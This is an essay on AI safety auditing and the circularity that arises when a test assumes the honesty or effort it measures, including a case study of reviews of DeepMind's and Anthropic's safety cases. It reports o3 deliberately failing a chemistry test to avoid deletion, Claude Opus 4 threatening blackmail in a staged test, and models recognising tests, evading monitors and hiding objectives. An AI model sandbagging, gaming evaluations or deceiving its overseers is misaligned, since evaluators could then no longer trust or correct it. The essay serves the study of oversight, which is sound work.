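# Whether a safety audit can detect violations of a property it assumes

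## What a safety audit is and what it has to take for granted

An AI safety audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, and sometimes of the company behind it, that aims to establish whether claims about the system's safety are true. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to answer questions and write software, and which increasingly use other tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. A safety property is a claim about how a system behaves or what it can do, such as "this model does not deceive its operators" or "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack". A violation is a state of the system in which the safety property is false, whether or not any test shows it. For example, a model that deceives its operators in one conversation out of ten thousand violates the first property even if it is honest in every conversation on the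 day of the test.

Writers differ over how much the word "audit" covers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it only for work by outsiders with deep access to non-public information, who verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the word to any formalized process of evaluating a model. The broader sense suits questions of evidence, because drawing a conclusion from a test result requires much the same assumptions whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.

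### Who audits, and what they can see

Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, testers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic commonly send a model harmful requests to check whether it refuses, and "red teams" try to get past its safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Some of this work is now automated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's alignment audits, which put a model in staged situations where it could, for instance, falsely report that it had finished a task or read a protected answer key. The developer ran 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios, 320 per model, and reported the share that a judge scored at 7 or above for the bad behaviour.

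Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release, as do outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues credit the two government bodies with finding problems that developers then fixed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see material including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers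 worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors' remits were narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages.

An auditor's access to a model limits what the auditor can infer. With black-box access, the auditor can only ask the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer does. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). A white-box auditor might look for a pattern of activations that accompanies known lies and check whether the same pattern appears when the model answers a safety question. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access. Some evaluators get access between these two levels. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies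 supplied their most capable internal models along with the raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

### From a claim to a conclusion

Evaluators cannot directly test a claim like "this model could not help an amateur build a biological weapon", so they use a stand-in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the modest example of testing whether the model can help people pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Evaluators must then make several inferences to get from the test score to the claim.

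*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks the procedure into four steps. The evaluators first work out which capabilities the harm would require and how these depend on one another. They then devise tasks that measure each capability. Next they run the tasks and convert each result into a probability that the model can solve that task. Finally they combine these probabilities into one for the dangerous capability as a whole. Most evaluators leave some of the steps implicit, and few write down probabilities.

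Every step needs a premise, something the auditor must take as true in order to read the evidence as evidence about the property. For claims of inability Balesni and colleagues name four:

- The list of relevant capabilities is complete.
- The tasks cover the list, or failure on the existing tasks predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tasks are realistic enough for performance on them to predict behaviour in deployment.
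- Elicitation, meaning everything the evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance, has come close to the model's ceiling, or the evaluators know how to extrapolate to it.

The fourth includes an assumption of a different character, namely that the model is not underperforming on purpose.

Published reports often leave such premises unstated. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they set out their context. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, but only 12 addressed their assumptions, and none received the top mark for assumptions. Because the scores measure reporting, a low one means that readers could not check what the evaluators assumed, even if the evaluators had thought about it.

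Test results often end up inside a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that wants a model to write code inside the company might argue that the model failed every test of sabotage, that skilled testers had tried hard to make it succeed, and that the risk of sabotage is therefore acceptably low. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes a cruder argument that companies had relied on to justify releases: a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe. That argument weakens as models improve, and once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer has to argue either that outside safeguards would stop it or that the model would not try.

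### Three kinds of claim

Auditors can be most confident when they report that a capability is present. A model that finds a flaw in a piece of software and writes a program to exploit it has shown that it can do so. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a result a lower bound, since the system can do at least this much and perhaps more. The result still depends on the scoring being right and the success being genuine. Genuine success is harder to take for granted than it used to be, because models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes. A model that found the answer key, for example, has shown a different skill from the one being tested. An auditor can usually tell whether a success was genuine by reading the record of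 the run.

One success proves that a model can do something, but proving that it cannot requires ruling out every way of getting it to succeed, including prompts, tools and methods of further training that nobody has yet invented. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises the work, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The original 5% therefore depended on the testers' effort as well as the model's ability.

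How much this matters depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart point out that to assess the risk of human misuse, evaluators need to find only the abilities that other humans could draw out of the model, which is hard but possible in principle. But a system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

Nothing in the GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of capability. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes an example of sandbagging from a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. We can't infer from this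 episode how often models sandbag in ordinary testing, because the researchers arranged the incentive, but it shows that a model's own behavior can make its score understate its ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, lists sandbagging as a hypothetical way for elicitation to fail. It proposes further training on the task as a partial safeguard but concedes that this could still leave some capabilities hidden.

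The claim that a disposition is absent needs still more premises. A disposition, which the technical literature usually calls a propensity, is a tendency to act in a certain way when given the chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task tells us little about when it will attempt it. To test for dispositions, auditors set up "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Suppose that a model working as an office assistant comes across a password it has no permission to use, and the activity log appears to be switched off. If it uses the password, the auditor has caught one instance of bad behaviour. If it doesn't, it may have no such disposition, but it may also have failed to notice the opportunity or recognised the set-up as a test.

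The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a scenario that gave models a chance to copy themselves out of the system before a shutdown. Several comparison models scored 0, the best possible result. In the transcripts the developer reviewed, these models had never considered copying themselves, because they did not notice that the shutdown would cut their work short. The score did not distinguish models that chose not to copy themselves from models that never noticed a reason to, and a more attentive model with the same dispositions might have scored worse.

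The other possibility is that the model recognises the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which lets it behave differently in the two. For example, a model might infer from an implausibly convenient password that no real company is involved. Bengio and colleagues report that models now make this distinction more often, and conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment (measured rates come later, with the evidence on tests and use). A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but the auditor has to assume this. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues for giving models realistic tasks instead of asking them what they would do, but grants that this kind of testing still assumes a model's responses are not "adversarially selected", meaning chosen so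 as to pass. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can demonstrate misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment.

Bad behaviour in a staged test also needs interpretation. In one experiment that Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses, researchers at Anthropic gave models a fictional user's emails, from which the models could learn of an affair and of a plan to switch them off, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had removed milder options one by one until blackmail was almost the only option left. The result shows what the model would do under those conditions. To draw conclusions about ordinary use, an auditor must also assume something about how similar the two situations are. Likewise, gaps in testing create uncertainty, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, but do not prove that a dangerous capability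 exists.

### Premises that fail along with the system

How much a passed audit should reassure anyone depends largely on its power, the probability that the audit reports a violation when there is one. An audit that would catch 18 out of 20 deceptive models has a power of 90%. Suppose that, before any test, an auditor puts the chance that a particular model is deceptive at π, that the audit has power w, and that honest models always pass. The chance that a model is deceptive, given that it passed, is then

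π(1 − w) / (π(1 − w) + 1 − π).

With π at 10% and power at 90%, a pass lowers the chance of deception to about 1%. With power at 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%, and with no power it stays at 10%, however many tests the model has passed.

Auditors rarely know their audit's power, so they have to estimate it from premises like the ones above. Many of those premises can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. For example, a grader may misread an answer, or a task may be easier than the real job. Such faults can seriously damage an audit, but they affect safe and unsafe models about equally, and auditors can reduce them with better tasks, more runs and a second grader.

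A safety audit also assumes that the model tries its best on a test and acts there as it would elsewhere. An honest model with nothing to hide gives an auditor little reason to doubt either premise. But a model that pursues aims its developers would reject has a motive to violate both, provided it can recognise a test and foresee the consequences of a bad result. An audit is circular if one of its premises is the property being tested, or tends to fail when that property fails. The *Beam Model Technical Report* sensibly excludes every run that the judge rated as evaluation-aware, but this removes only awareness that the judge can detect. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, but gives no sign of this, the run stays in the sample and counts in the model's favour. The audit is therefore more likely to pass models that are more deceptive and better at deception.

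## Assuming a property in order to refute it, and assuming it in order to read the evidence

### Hypotheses and premises

An audit can assume the property it tests without being circular. Statisticians routinely assume that a hypothesis is true, work out what data it would make likely, and reject it if the actual data are very different. Suppose a developer claims that a coding agent falsely reports finishing a task at most once per thousand tasks. The auditor provisionally accepts the claim, gives the agent a thousand tasks and finds eight false reports. If the claim were true, eight or more false reports would occur in about one such audit in 100,000, so the auditor has good reason to reject the claim. This isn't circular because the auditor used the assumption only to derive a prediction that the data could contradict.

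How the auditor counts false reports determines whether the data could contradict the claim that the agent is honest. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, counts a report as a falsification when the model makes an explicit false claim and the execution record contradicts it. This record logs what the model's code and tools did, so it shows an unfinished task whether or not the agent is honest. Suppose the auditor has no log and instead asks the agent after each task whether its report was true. An agent that falsifies reports will probably answer yes, so the count will come out near zero and the claim will seem to hold. This auditor has assumed the agent is honest in order to interpret its answers, so honesty is a premise of the audit as well as the hypothesis being tested.

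Even a well-designed test checks its hypothesis only in combination with other assumptions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a P value is the probability of data at least as far from the prediction as those observed, if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. One of these assumptions is the hypothesis, and another is that the researchers followed the protocol. A very small P value shows that the data fit the whole set of assumptions badly, but not which assumption is wrong, so the auditor who found eight false reports still has to rule out a faulty log. A large P value does not show that the hypothesis is true, because the data may fit many other hypotheses equally well. In an audit of honesty, unlike in most research, a false hypothesis can make a breach of protocol more likely, because the party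 under test helps to produce the data.

In *Testability and Candor*, Roush (2005) defines a theory as lacking candour in a test if its truth affects the probability of some assumption about how the test works, and thereby the probability that the outcome is reliable. The same theory can therefore lack candour in one test but not in another. "This agent reports its work honestly" lacks candour when the auditor interviews the agent, but not when the auditor reads the log. In Roush's example, someone tests whether a company called Acme makes accurate clocks by watching one in a windowless room with no other timepiece. The clock runs smoothly for hours. The observer has seen nothing wrong but has learned nothing about the clock's accuracy, and could conclude that it shows the right time only by assuming that Acme's clocks are accurate.

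Roush was replying in part to Hudson, another philosopher, who had argued that such circularity is harmless if the experimenter is willing to question the theory when results go against it. In the windowless room no result will go against the theory, so this willingness makes no difference. Roush thinks we should distrust such tests by default, but that independent evidence can make them trustworthy. For example, someone might use a mercury thermometer to test whether all fluids expand when heated, though the thermometer works only if mercury does. They can check the thermometer against an instrument that measures temperature by electrical resistance, which requires no assumption about volume. As these checks accumulate, trust in the mercury thermometer depends less on the theory.

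### Three forms of dependence

A premise can depend on the tested property in three ways. It can be the property itself, it can follow from the property, or a common cause can make both fail.

An auditor who asks a model whether it is honest, and counts a yes in its favour, is assuming the honesty that the question is meant to test. The auditor also needs the model to know the answer. For *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and to a version further trained to have a hidden objective known to the researchers. The ordinary model gave false confessions to four of the questions, saying among other things that it had a hidden objective and that its training had taught it to conceal its motivations. The researchers also warn that the trained version may have been unable to detect its own objective.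 In the experiments in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned a behaviour much earlier in training than they learned to describe it faithfully. An auditor who questioned a model between those two points could get a wrong answer even if the model did not intend to mislead.

Researchers have tried to make self-reports more trustworthy by training models to confess. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025, *Spilling the Beans*) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to confess hidden objectives under questioning, even when instructed to conceal them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes rewarding a separate confession for honesty alone, so that admitting a violation does not reduce the model's reward. Across tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to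 confess in 4.4% of cases on average. From OpenAI's wording, this figure seems to count cases in which the model obeyed, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Researchers in both projects could measure how often a model confessed, which is better than assuming it is honest, but only for violations they already knew about. A model that could predict which omissions would go unnoticed might learn to confess only its other violations.

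A capability score depends on the property less directly. An auditor who reads a low score as a lack of ability assumes that the model tried. If the ability is deception, this assumption follows from the property, because a model that cannot deceive cannot fail on purpose and pass the result off as its best. The inference therefore works for every model that has the property but can be wrong for those that lack it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this objection to a Google DeepMind safety case, which on the reviewers' reading assumes the inability it is meant to demonstrate. The link is looser for a chemistry test, since a model can be both an expert chemist and honest. The auditor then needs separate evidence about the model's aims to justify assuming that it tried.

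*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* explicitly presents the presumption of effort as a hypothesis about tasks whose results people can check. If it is true, evaluators could measure a model's ability on these tasks even if the model were misaligned and conspiring against them, provided they could identify exceptions to the hypothesis in advance. The main reason to believe it is that evaluators can train a model on the task. If they train it on correct examples, the model could hold back only by resisting the training, which is probably much harder than giving a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning gives weaker assurance because it rewards successes the model produces, and a model could avoid ever producing one.

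*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) largely supports this. It tested models that researchers had set up to sandbag. Black-box methods failed to detect the sandbagging because the models imitated a weaker model well, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored their full performance. Like the electrical thermometer, training gives a second measurement that depends less on the disputed premise. However, training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so a higher score after training does not prove sandbagging.

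Because some patients feign impairment, neuropsychologists sometimes test effort directly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a person who doesn't know the answers to a forced-choice test will score at about chance, while a person who scores well below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with two options each, guessing gives 30 or fewer correct answers only about four times in 100,000. The method has not transferred well to AI so far. When the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The method would also miss a model that knew the answers but guessed at random, because it would score at chance.

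In the remaining form of dependence, a single cause can make both the property and the premise fail, even if neither implies the other and nobody hides anything. Evaluators often use one language model to judge the answers of another, on the premise that the judge recognises wrong answers. If both models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the judge approves the other model's wrong answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that, in clinical text, a GPT-based judge may give high marks to errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, most of all when the models come from the same provider or family as the judge.

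Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and estimate that the ten together supply about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same result with n = 10 and ρ = 0.21. The formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ, so at this correlation any number of judges would supply less information than five independent ones.

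### What a pass is worth

A worked example shows how much a pass depends on its premise. Suppose that a safe system passes an audit with probability 0.99, a violator that does not hide passes with probability 0.2, and a violator that hides passes with probability 0.99, just like a safe system. Before the audit, the auditor puts the probability of a violation at 10%. If h is the share of violators that hide, a violator passes with probability

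0.2(1 − h) + 0.99h = 0.2 + 0.79h,

and by Bayes' rule the probability of a violation after a pass is

0.1(0.2 + 0.79h) / (0.1(0.2 + 0.79h) + 0.9 × 0.99).

The same reasoning gives the probability of a violation after the system fails the audit.

| Share of violators that hide | Probability of a violation after a pass | Probability of a violation after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 90% |
| Half | 6.3% | 82% |
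| Nine in ten | 9.3% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who assumes that no violator hides will report 2.2%. If all of them hide, the right figure is still 10%, and the audit has provided no information. Roush reaches the same conclusion about tests in which the theory being tested is the only reason to trust the outcome. Most of the reduction from 10% to 2.2% therefore comes from the premise that violators don't hide, and the auditor can claim that reduction only with independent evidence for the premise.

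More tests of the same kind do not solve the problem. Suppose that half of all violators hide, and that the system passes many such tests, each with the same probabilities and independent of the others. The passes eventually rule out the violators that do not hide, but they cannot distinguish the hidden ones from safe systems, which pass just as often. The probability of a violation therefore levels off at about 5.3%. After a single pass, about 83% of the remaining violators are ones that hide, and further tests of this kind would miss them.

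The calculation doesn't require a violator to "hide" on purpose. If the judge has the same fault as a violator, that violator also passes about as often as a safe system, so it belongs in the same group as a model that deceives deliberately.

### What a finding is worth

The right-hand column of the table shows that a failed audit remains strong evidence of a violation over most of the range. Even if half of all violators hide, a fail raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 82%. Hiding makes fails rarer, but it doesn't make safe systems more likely to fail, so the fails still come mostly from real violators. A violation that an audit finds is therefore usually real, while a pass is only as reliable as the assumption it depends on.

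A finding loses its advantage if safe systems fail often enough, much as a pass loses value when violators hide. The table assumes that only 1% of safe systems fail. If an artificial scenario raised this to 10%, and no violator hid, a fail would mean a violation only 47% of the time instead of 90%. The probability of a violation after a pass would hardly change, rising from 2.2% to 2.4%.

Role-play is one possible source of false alarms. When Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair in Anthropic's staged test, it might have been ready to do the same to a real person, or it might have recognised the scenario as fiction and continued the story. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 considered, during an evaluation, whether something it saw was "a clue for a policy test". A model that suspects it is being tested might do what it thinks the test calls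 for. The record shows that Claude Opus 4 made the threat, but to conclude that it would threaten a real person, the auditor must also assume that it took the scenario seriously.

That premise can be false even when the model is safe, and auditors can investigate it. They can make the scenario more believable, remove cues that suggest fiction, or check how often models with no known fault do the same thing. A finding gives auditors a particular act to examine in this way, but when a model that hides well passes, they have only a record that looks like an honest model's.

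Clear rules for reading the record also prevent some false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, a failed task or a tool error does not count as deception if the agent reports it faithfully. A model is treated as knowing the output of code it ran only from the next turn, so an agent that reported success before seeing an error message was not lying about that error. The benchmark also separates uncertain verdicts from innocent ones. This matters because judge models sometimes report faults that aren't there, as well as miss real ones, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* notes.

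Confessions are a harder case because the evidence for a violation comes from the party whose honesty is in doubt. A confession of dishonesty reveals a violation if it is true, and also if it is a lie, since lying is itself a violation. But it could also be an honest mistake, as the false confessions of the ordinary Llama model probably were. An auditor who relied only on that model's answers would have reported a hidden objective it didn't have.

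## A worked case of an argument that a model is unable to scheme

A developer can try to avoid the question of whether a model is honest by arguing that the model lacks the abilities needed to do serious harm in secret. Google DeepMind argued this about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., May 2025). The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers published their review of the argument in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found DeepMind unusually explicit about how the argument works and what might undermine it, so readers can see where the conclusion depends on itself.

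### DeepMind's argument

Without its sub-claims, the safety case runs as follows:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out relevant details of its deployment and use them, for example by noticing which actions a monitor records. DeepMind argues that a model would need stealth because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, and a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cites expert consensus to support the need for situational awareness.

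The evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from eleven tests of awareness and five of stealth. In most of the awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a Linux computer and cannot finish its task unless it realises that it must change a configuration file. In one stealth test it has to find an opportunity for subversion and then cover its tracks, and in another it has to phrase prohibited content so that an automatic monitor misses it. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in 50 trials the model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests, and had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. Google describes this as poor performance on awareness and moderate performance on stealth, and concludes that the model had not reached the threshold at which Google would take extra precautions against it.

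Chance alone is unlikely to explain the awareness results. If a model fails a test in all 50 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on that test is below about 6%. But if the model wasn't trying in those trials, it may be able to succeed more often than that.

The argument is logically valid, and it seems to have a safety margin, because its conclusion still holds if DeepMind is wrong about only one of the two abilities, stealth or awareness. Suppose that after the tests there is a 10% chance that the model has the stealth in question and a 10% chance that it has the awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But if a single cause could have hidden both abilities, such as the model deliberately underperforming on every test, the chance may be as high as 10%, and the margin disappears.

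DeepMind's conclusion also covers the possibility that the model is misaligned, so DeepMind does not have to prove that it is aligned. This makes the argument more ambitious, but it also means that DeepMind cannot cite the model's good intentions as a reason to think it tried its best. An evaluator who believed in those intentions could do so, but DeepMind has undertaken to show that the model would be safe without them.

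### What the reviewers found

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or about four person-months altogether. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. Their method, Assurance 2.0, comes from the engineering of safety-critical systems. The writer of a safety case sets out claims, the arguments that connect them and the underlying evidence, and justifies each step separately. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The writer must either answer each defeater or assess the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable. The goal is a case in which no remaining doubt could credibly change the conclusion.

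The reviewers found many unanswered defeaters, several of which DeepMind had listed itself. Some concern the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for the sub-claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offer two counterexamples in which nobody had to be stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

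These examples are evidence against DeepMind's headline claim, which covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming that most of the paper defends, because both were accidents, and a saboteur would have to get a harmful change past people who might be looking for one. The Knight Capital loss was also below $1 billion, the threshold the reviewers chose for severe harm because DeepMind had not defined it. A stronger objection is that a model's surroundings may supply what the model lacks. An engineer might put internal security documents into a prompt, so the model would not need to discover how its deployment works. The software around the model might also combine individually harmless actions into a harmful sequence that no monitor flags.

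The eleven awareness tests provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, one involves repairing a broken tool, and one involves finding information in logs, so the reviewers count them as about three distinct tests. All of them measure whether the model acted on a fact about its situation, so a model that is aware of the fact might still fail because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Most take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many conversations.

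The reviewers find only two of the five stealth tests informative, those for covering tracks and evading the monitor. They give less weight to a long strategic task because a model could fail it through poor planning. They count the other two tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, current models steered a person towards a bad decision without detection 35–56% of the time, but the reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

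They weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely the results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They gave no numbers because they thought any probabilities they assigned would be too subjective.

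The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as research. If it was research, some of their complaints are too harsh, such as the one about the lack of a numerical risk target. But the problem with how DeepMind interprets the test scores would remain either way.

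### Two explanations for the same scores

A model could get the scores that Google reported either because it lacks situational awareness or because it recognised the tests, foresaw that a high score would bring restrictions, and failed on purpose. The reviewers conclude that the safety case "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate", since even modest strategic awareness would give a model the means and the incentive to underperform. A model would have that incentive only if it had aims it wanted to protect, but DeepMind allows for this in its own argument with the phrase "even if misaligned".

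The low scores are still evidence against a third possibility, that the model is aware and tries its best. Suppose that an evaluator assigns the probabilities in the middle column below before the tests, and that a model of this third kind would certainly have succeeded.

| Hypothesis about the model | Before the tests | After it fails them |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks awareness | 80% | 94% |
| It is aware and tries its best | 15% | 0% |
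| It is aware and underperforms on purpose | 5% | 6% |

The evaluator can now be more confident that the model lacks awareness. But this hypothesis is still 16 times as probable as deliberate underperformance, just as it was before the tests. However often the model fails, that ratio comes entirely from the evaluator's prior beliefs.

A model that wanted to pass would have to hide only one of the two abilities, because DeepMind requires only one to be missing. The model could do moderately well on the stealth tests and deliberately fail the awareness tests. Google reported roughly this pattern, though we would also expect it from a model that really is better at stealth than at awareness.

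According to the reviewers, DeepMind lists sandbagging and evaluation awareness among the reasons a failed test may understate a model's ability. It still expects the safety case to hold in the near future, and applies it to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors only within four months. The reviewers reply that DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, gave no argument for ruling it out, and did not work out how the conclusion would change if some sandbagging had occurred.

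A defender of DeepMind could also argue that models will be able to pass the awareness tests before they can hide that ability. To sandbag convincingly, a model must recognise the test, predict what its developer will do with the score, and fail believably every time. This is probably harder than noticing that a configuration file needs changing. If so, a developer who tests often enough should catch models that have the ability but cannot yet hide it.

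I think this is the best reply available, but it depends on models becoming more capable gradually and on sandbagging being hard in practice. When OpenAI's o3 failed its chemistry test on purpose, the hidden note had given the model much of what it would otherwise have had to work out. The reviewers warn that a deployment might do the same.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Evaluators could train a copy of the model to perform the awareness tasks, since they can easily check whether it has changed a configuration file. A model that had been hiding the ability should improve after very few examples, while one that lacked it should need more. Training can also raise the scores of models that have hidden nothing, so evaluators would need to compare the model's improvement with that of a similar model they had good reason to think was not hiding anything.

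They would also have to separate the skill they are measuring from the skill they are teaching. If they train the model on one configuration task and it then passes the other eight, the training may have brought out an ability it already had, or it may have taught the model to look for configuration files. They would learn more by training it on the configuration tasks and testing it on a different kind of task, such as finding information in logs. DeepMind's collection has only about three distinct kinds of test, which leaves little room for this.

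A comparison with weaker models would rely on a different assumption, that the weaker models were trying. This is easier to believe of them than of the model under test, because models too limited to sandbag should fail only when they can't do the task. Evaluators could plot the weaker models' scores against a general measure of ability and predict the score of a stronger model. A result far below the prediction would suggest that the stronger model was holding back. This would not work if all the models scored zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on most of the awareness tests. Evaluators would need tasks that give credit for partial progress, or easier measures of awareness. Berglund and colleagues (2023) and Laine and colleagues (2024), whom DeepMind cites, developed such measures and, according to the reviewers, found that situational awareness seems to increase with model size. If a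 model scored well on their questions and badly on DeepMind's tasks, evaluators would have reason to investigate the difference.

Evaluators could also look for signs of hidden situational awareness in records of the model's ordinary work. The reviewers point out that situational awareness is commercially useful, because an agent that understands its environment gets more work done. Developers therefore reward it during training. A model that concealed it everywhere would lose those rewards and become a noticeably worse product. To avoid this, it would have to conceal the ability only in tests, and the records of its ordinary work might then show it changing configuration files whenever they got in its way. An evaluator who found no such cases in a large sample of suitable tasks would have better reason to think the model lacked the ability. This method would miss a model that rarely used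 its awareness, and it requires the developer to keep good records and share them with the evaluator.

None of these methods is conclusive, but they can fail for different reasons. If they all suggested an honest failure, a sceptic would have to suppose that the model resisted training, happened to match a trend set by weaker models, and gave up the benefits of awareness in ordinary use. That is much less plausible than supposing that it recognised a few similar tests.

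### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has made a more modest claim about its own models, and it gave its outside reviewers much more access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking misaligned actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied this assessment to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and to future models within a stated scope. Because the claim is an estimate of risk, Anthropic could raise it if it came to think that sandbagging on the tests was more likely, whereas the same doubt would leave DeepMind's claim that the model *could not* cause severe harm unsupported.

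METR saw unredacted drafts and other material that Anthropic did not publish. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it reviewed two versions, from 11 February and 3 March 2026, and separately assessed whether the information was adequate and whether the analysis was rigorous. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly, but names places where more analysis would have helped. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March draft, and promised to publish a new review if any other changes affected its opinion.

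METR was more doubtful about a separate Anthropic report from February 2026, which included a section on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions the section's survey evidence because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It adds that the section's argument overlooks that AI could greatly speed up research before it can fully automate it. These are ordinary weaknesses that Anthropic could address with better measurements and a broader argument, and any errors in the survey answers would not come from a model's scheming.

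Even with this much access, the reviewers of the 2025 report had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and they did not think their methods would withstand a developer who tried to game the review. They also thought that techniques like those in the report would be insufficient once models could subvert evaluations. Access to internal documents helps reviewers check what a developer did, but it doesn't show whether the model was trying when the developer tested it.

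### Declaring and testing assumptions

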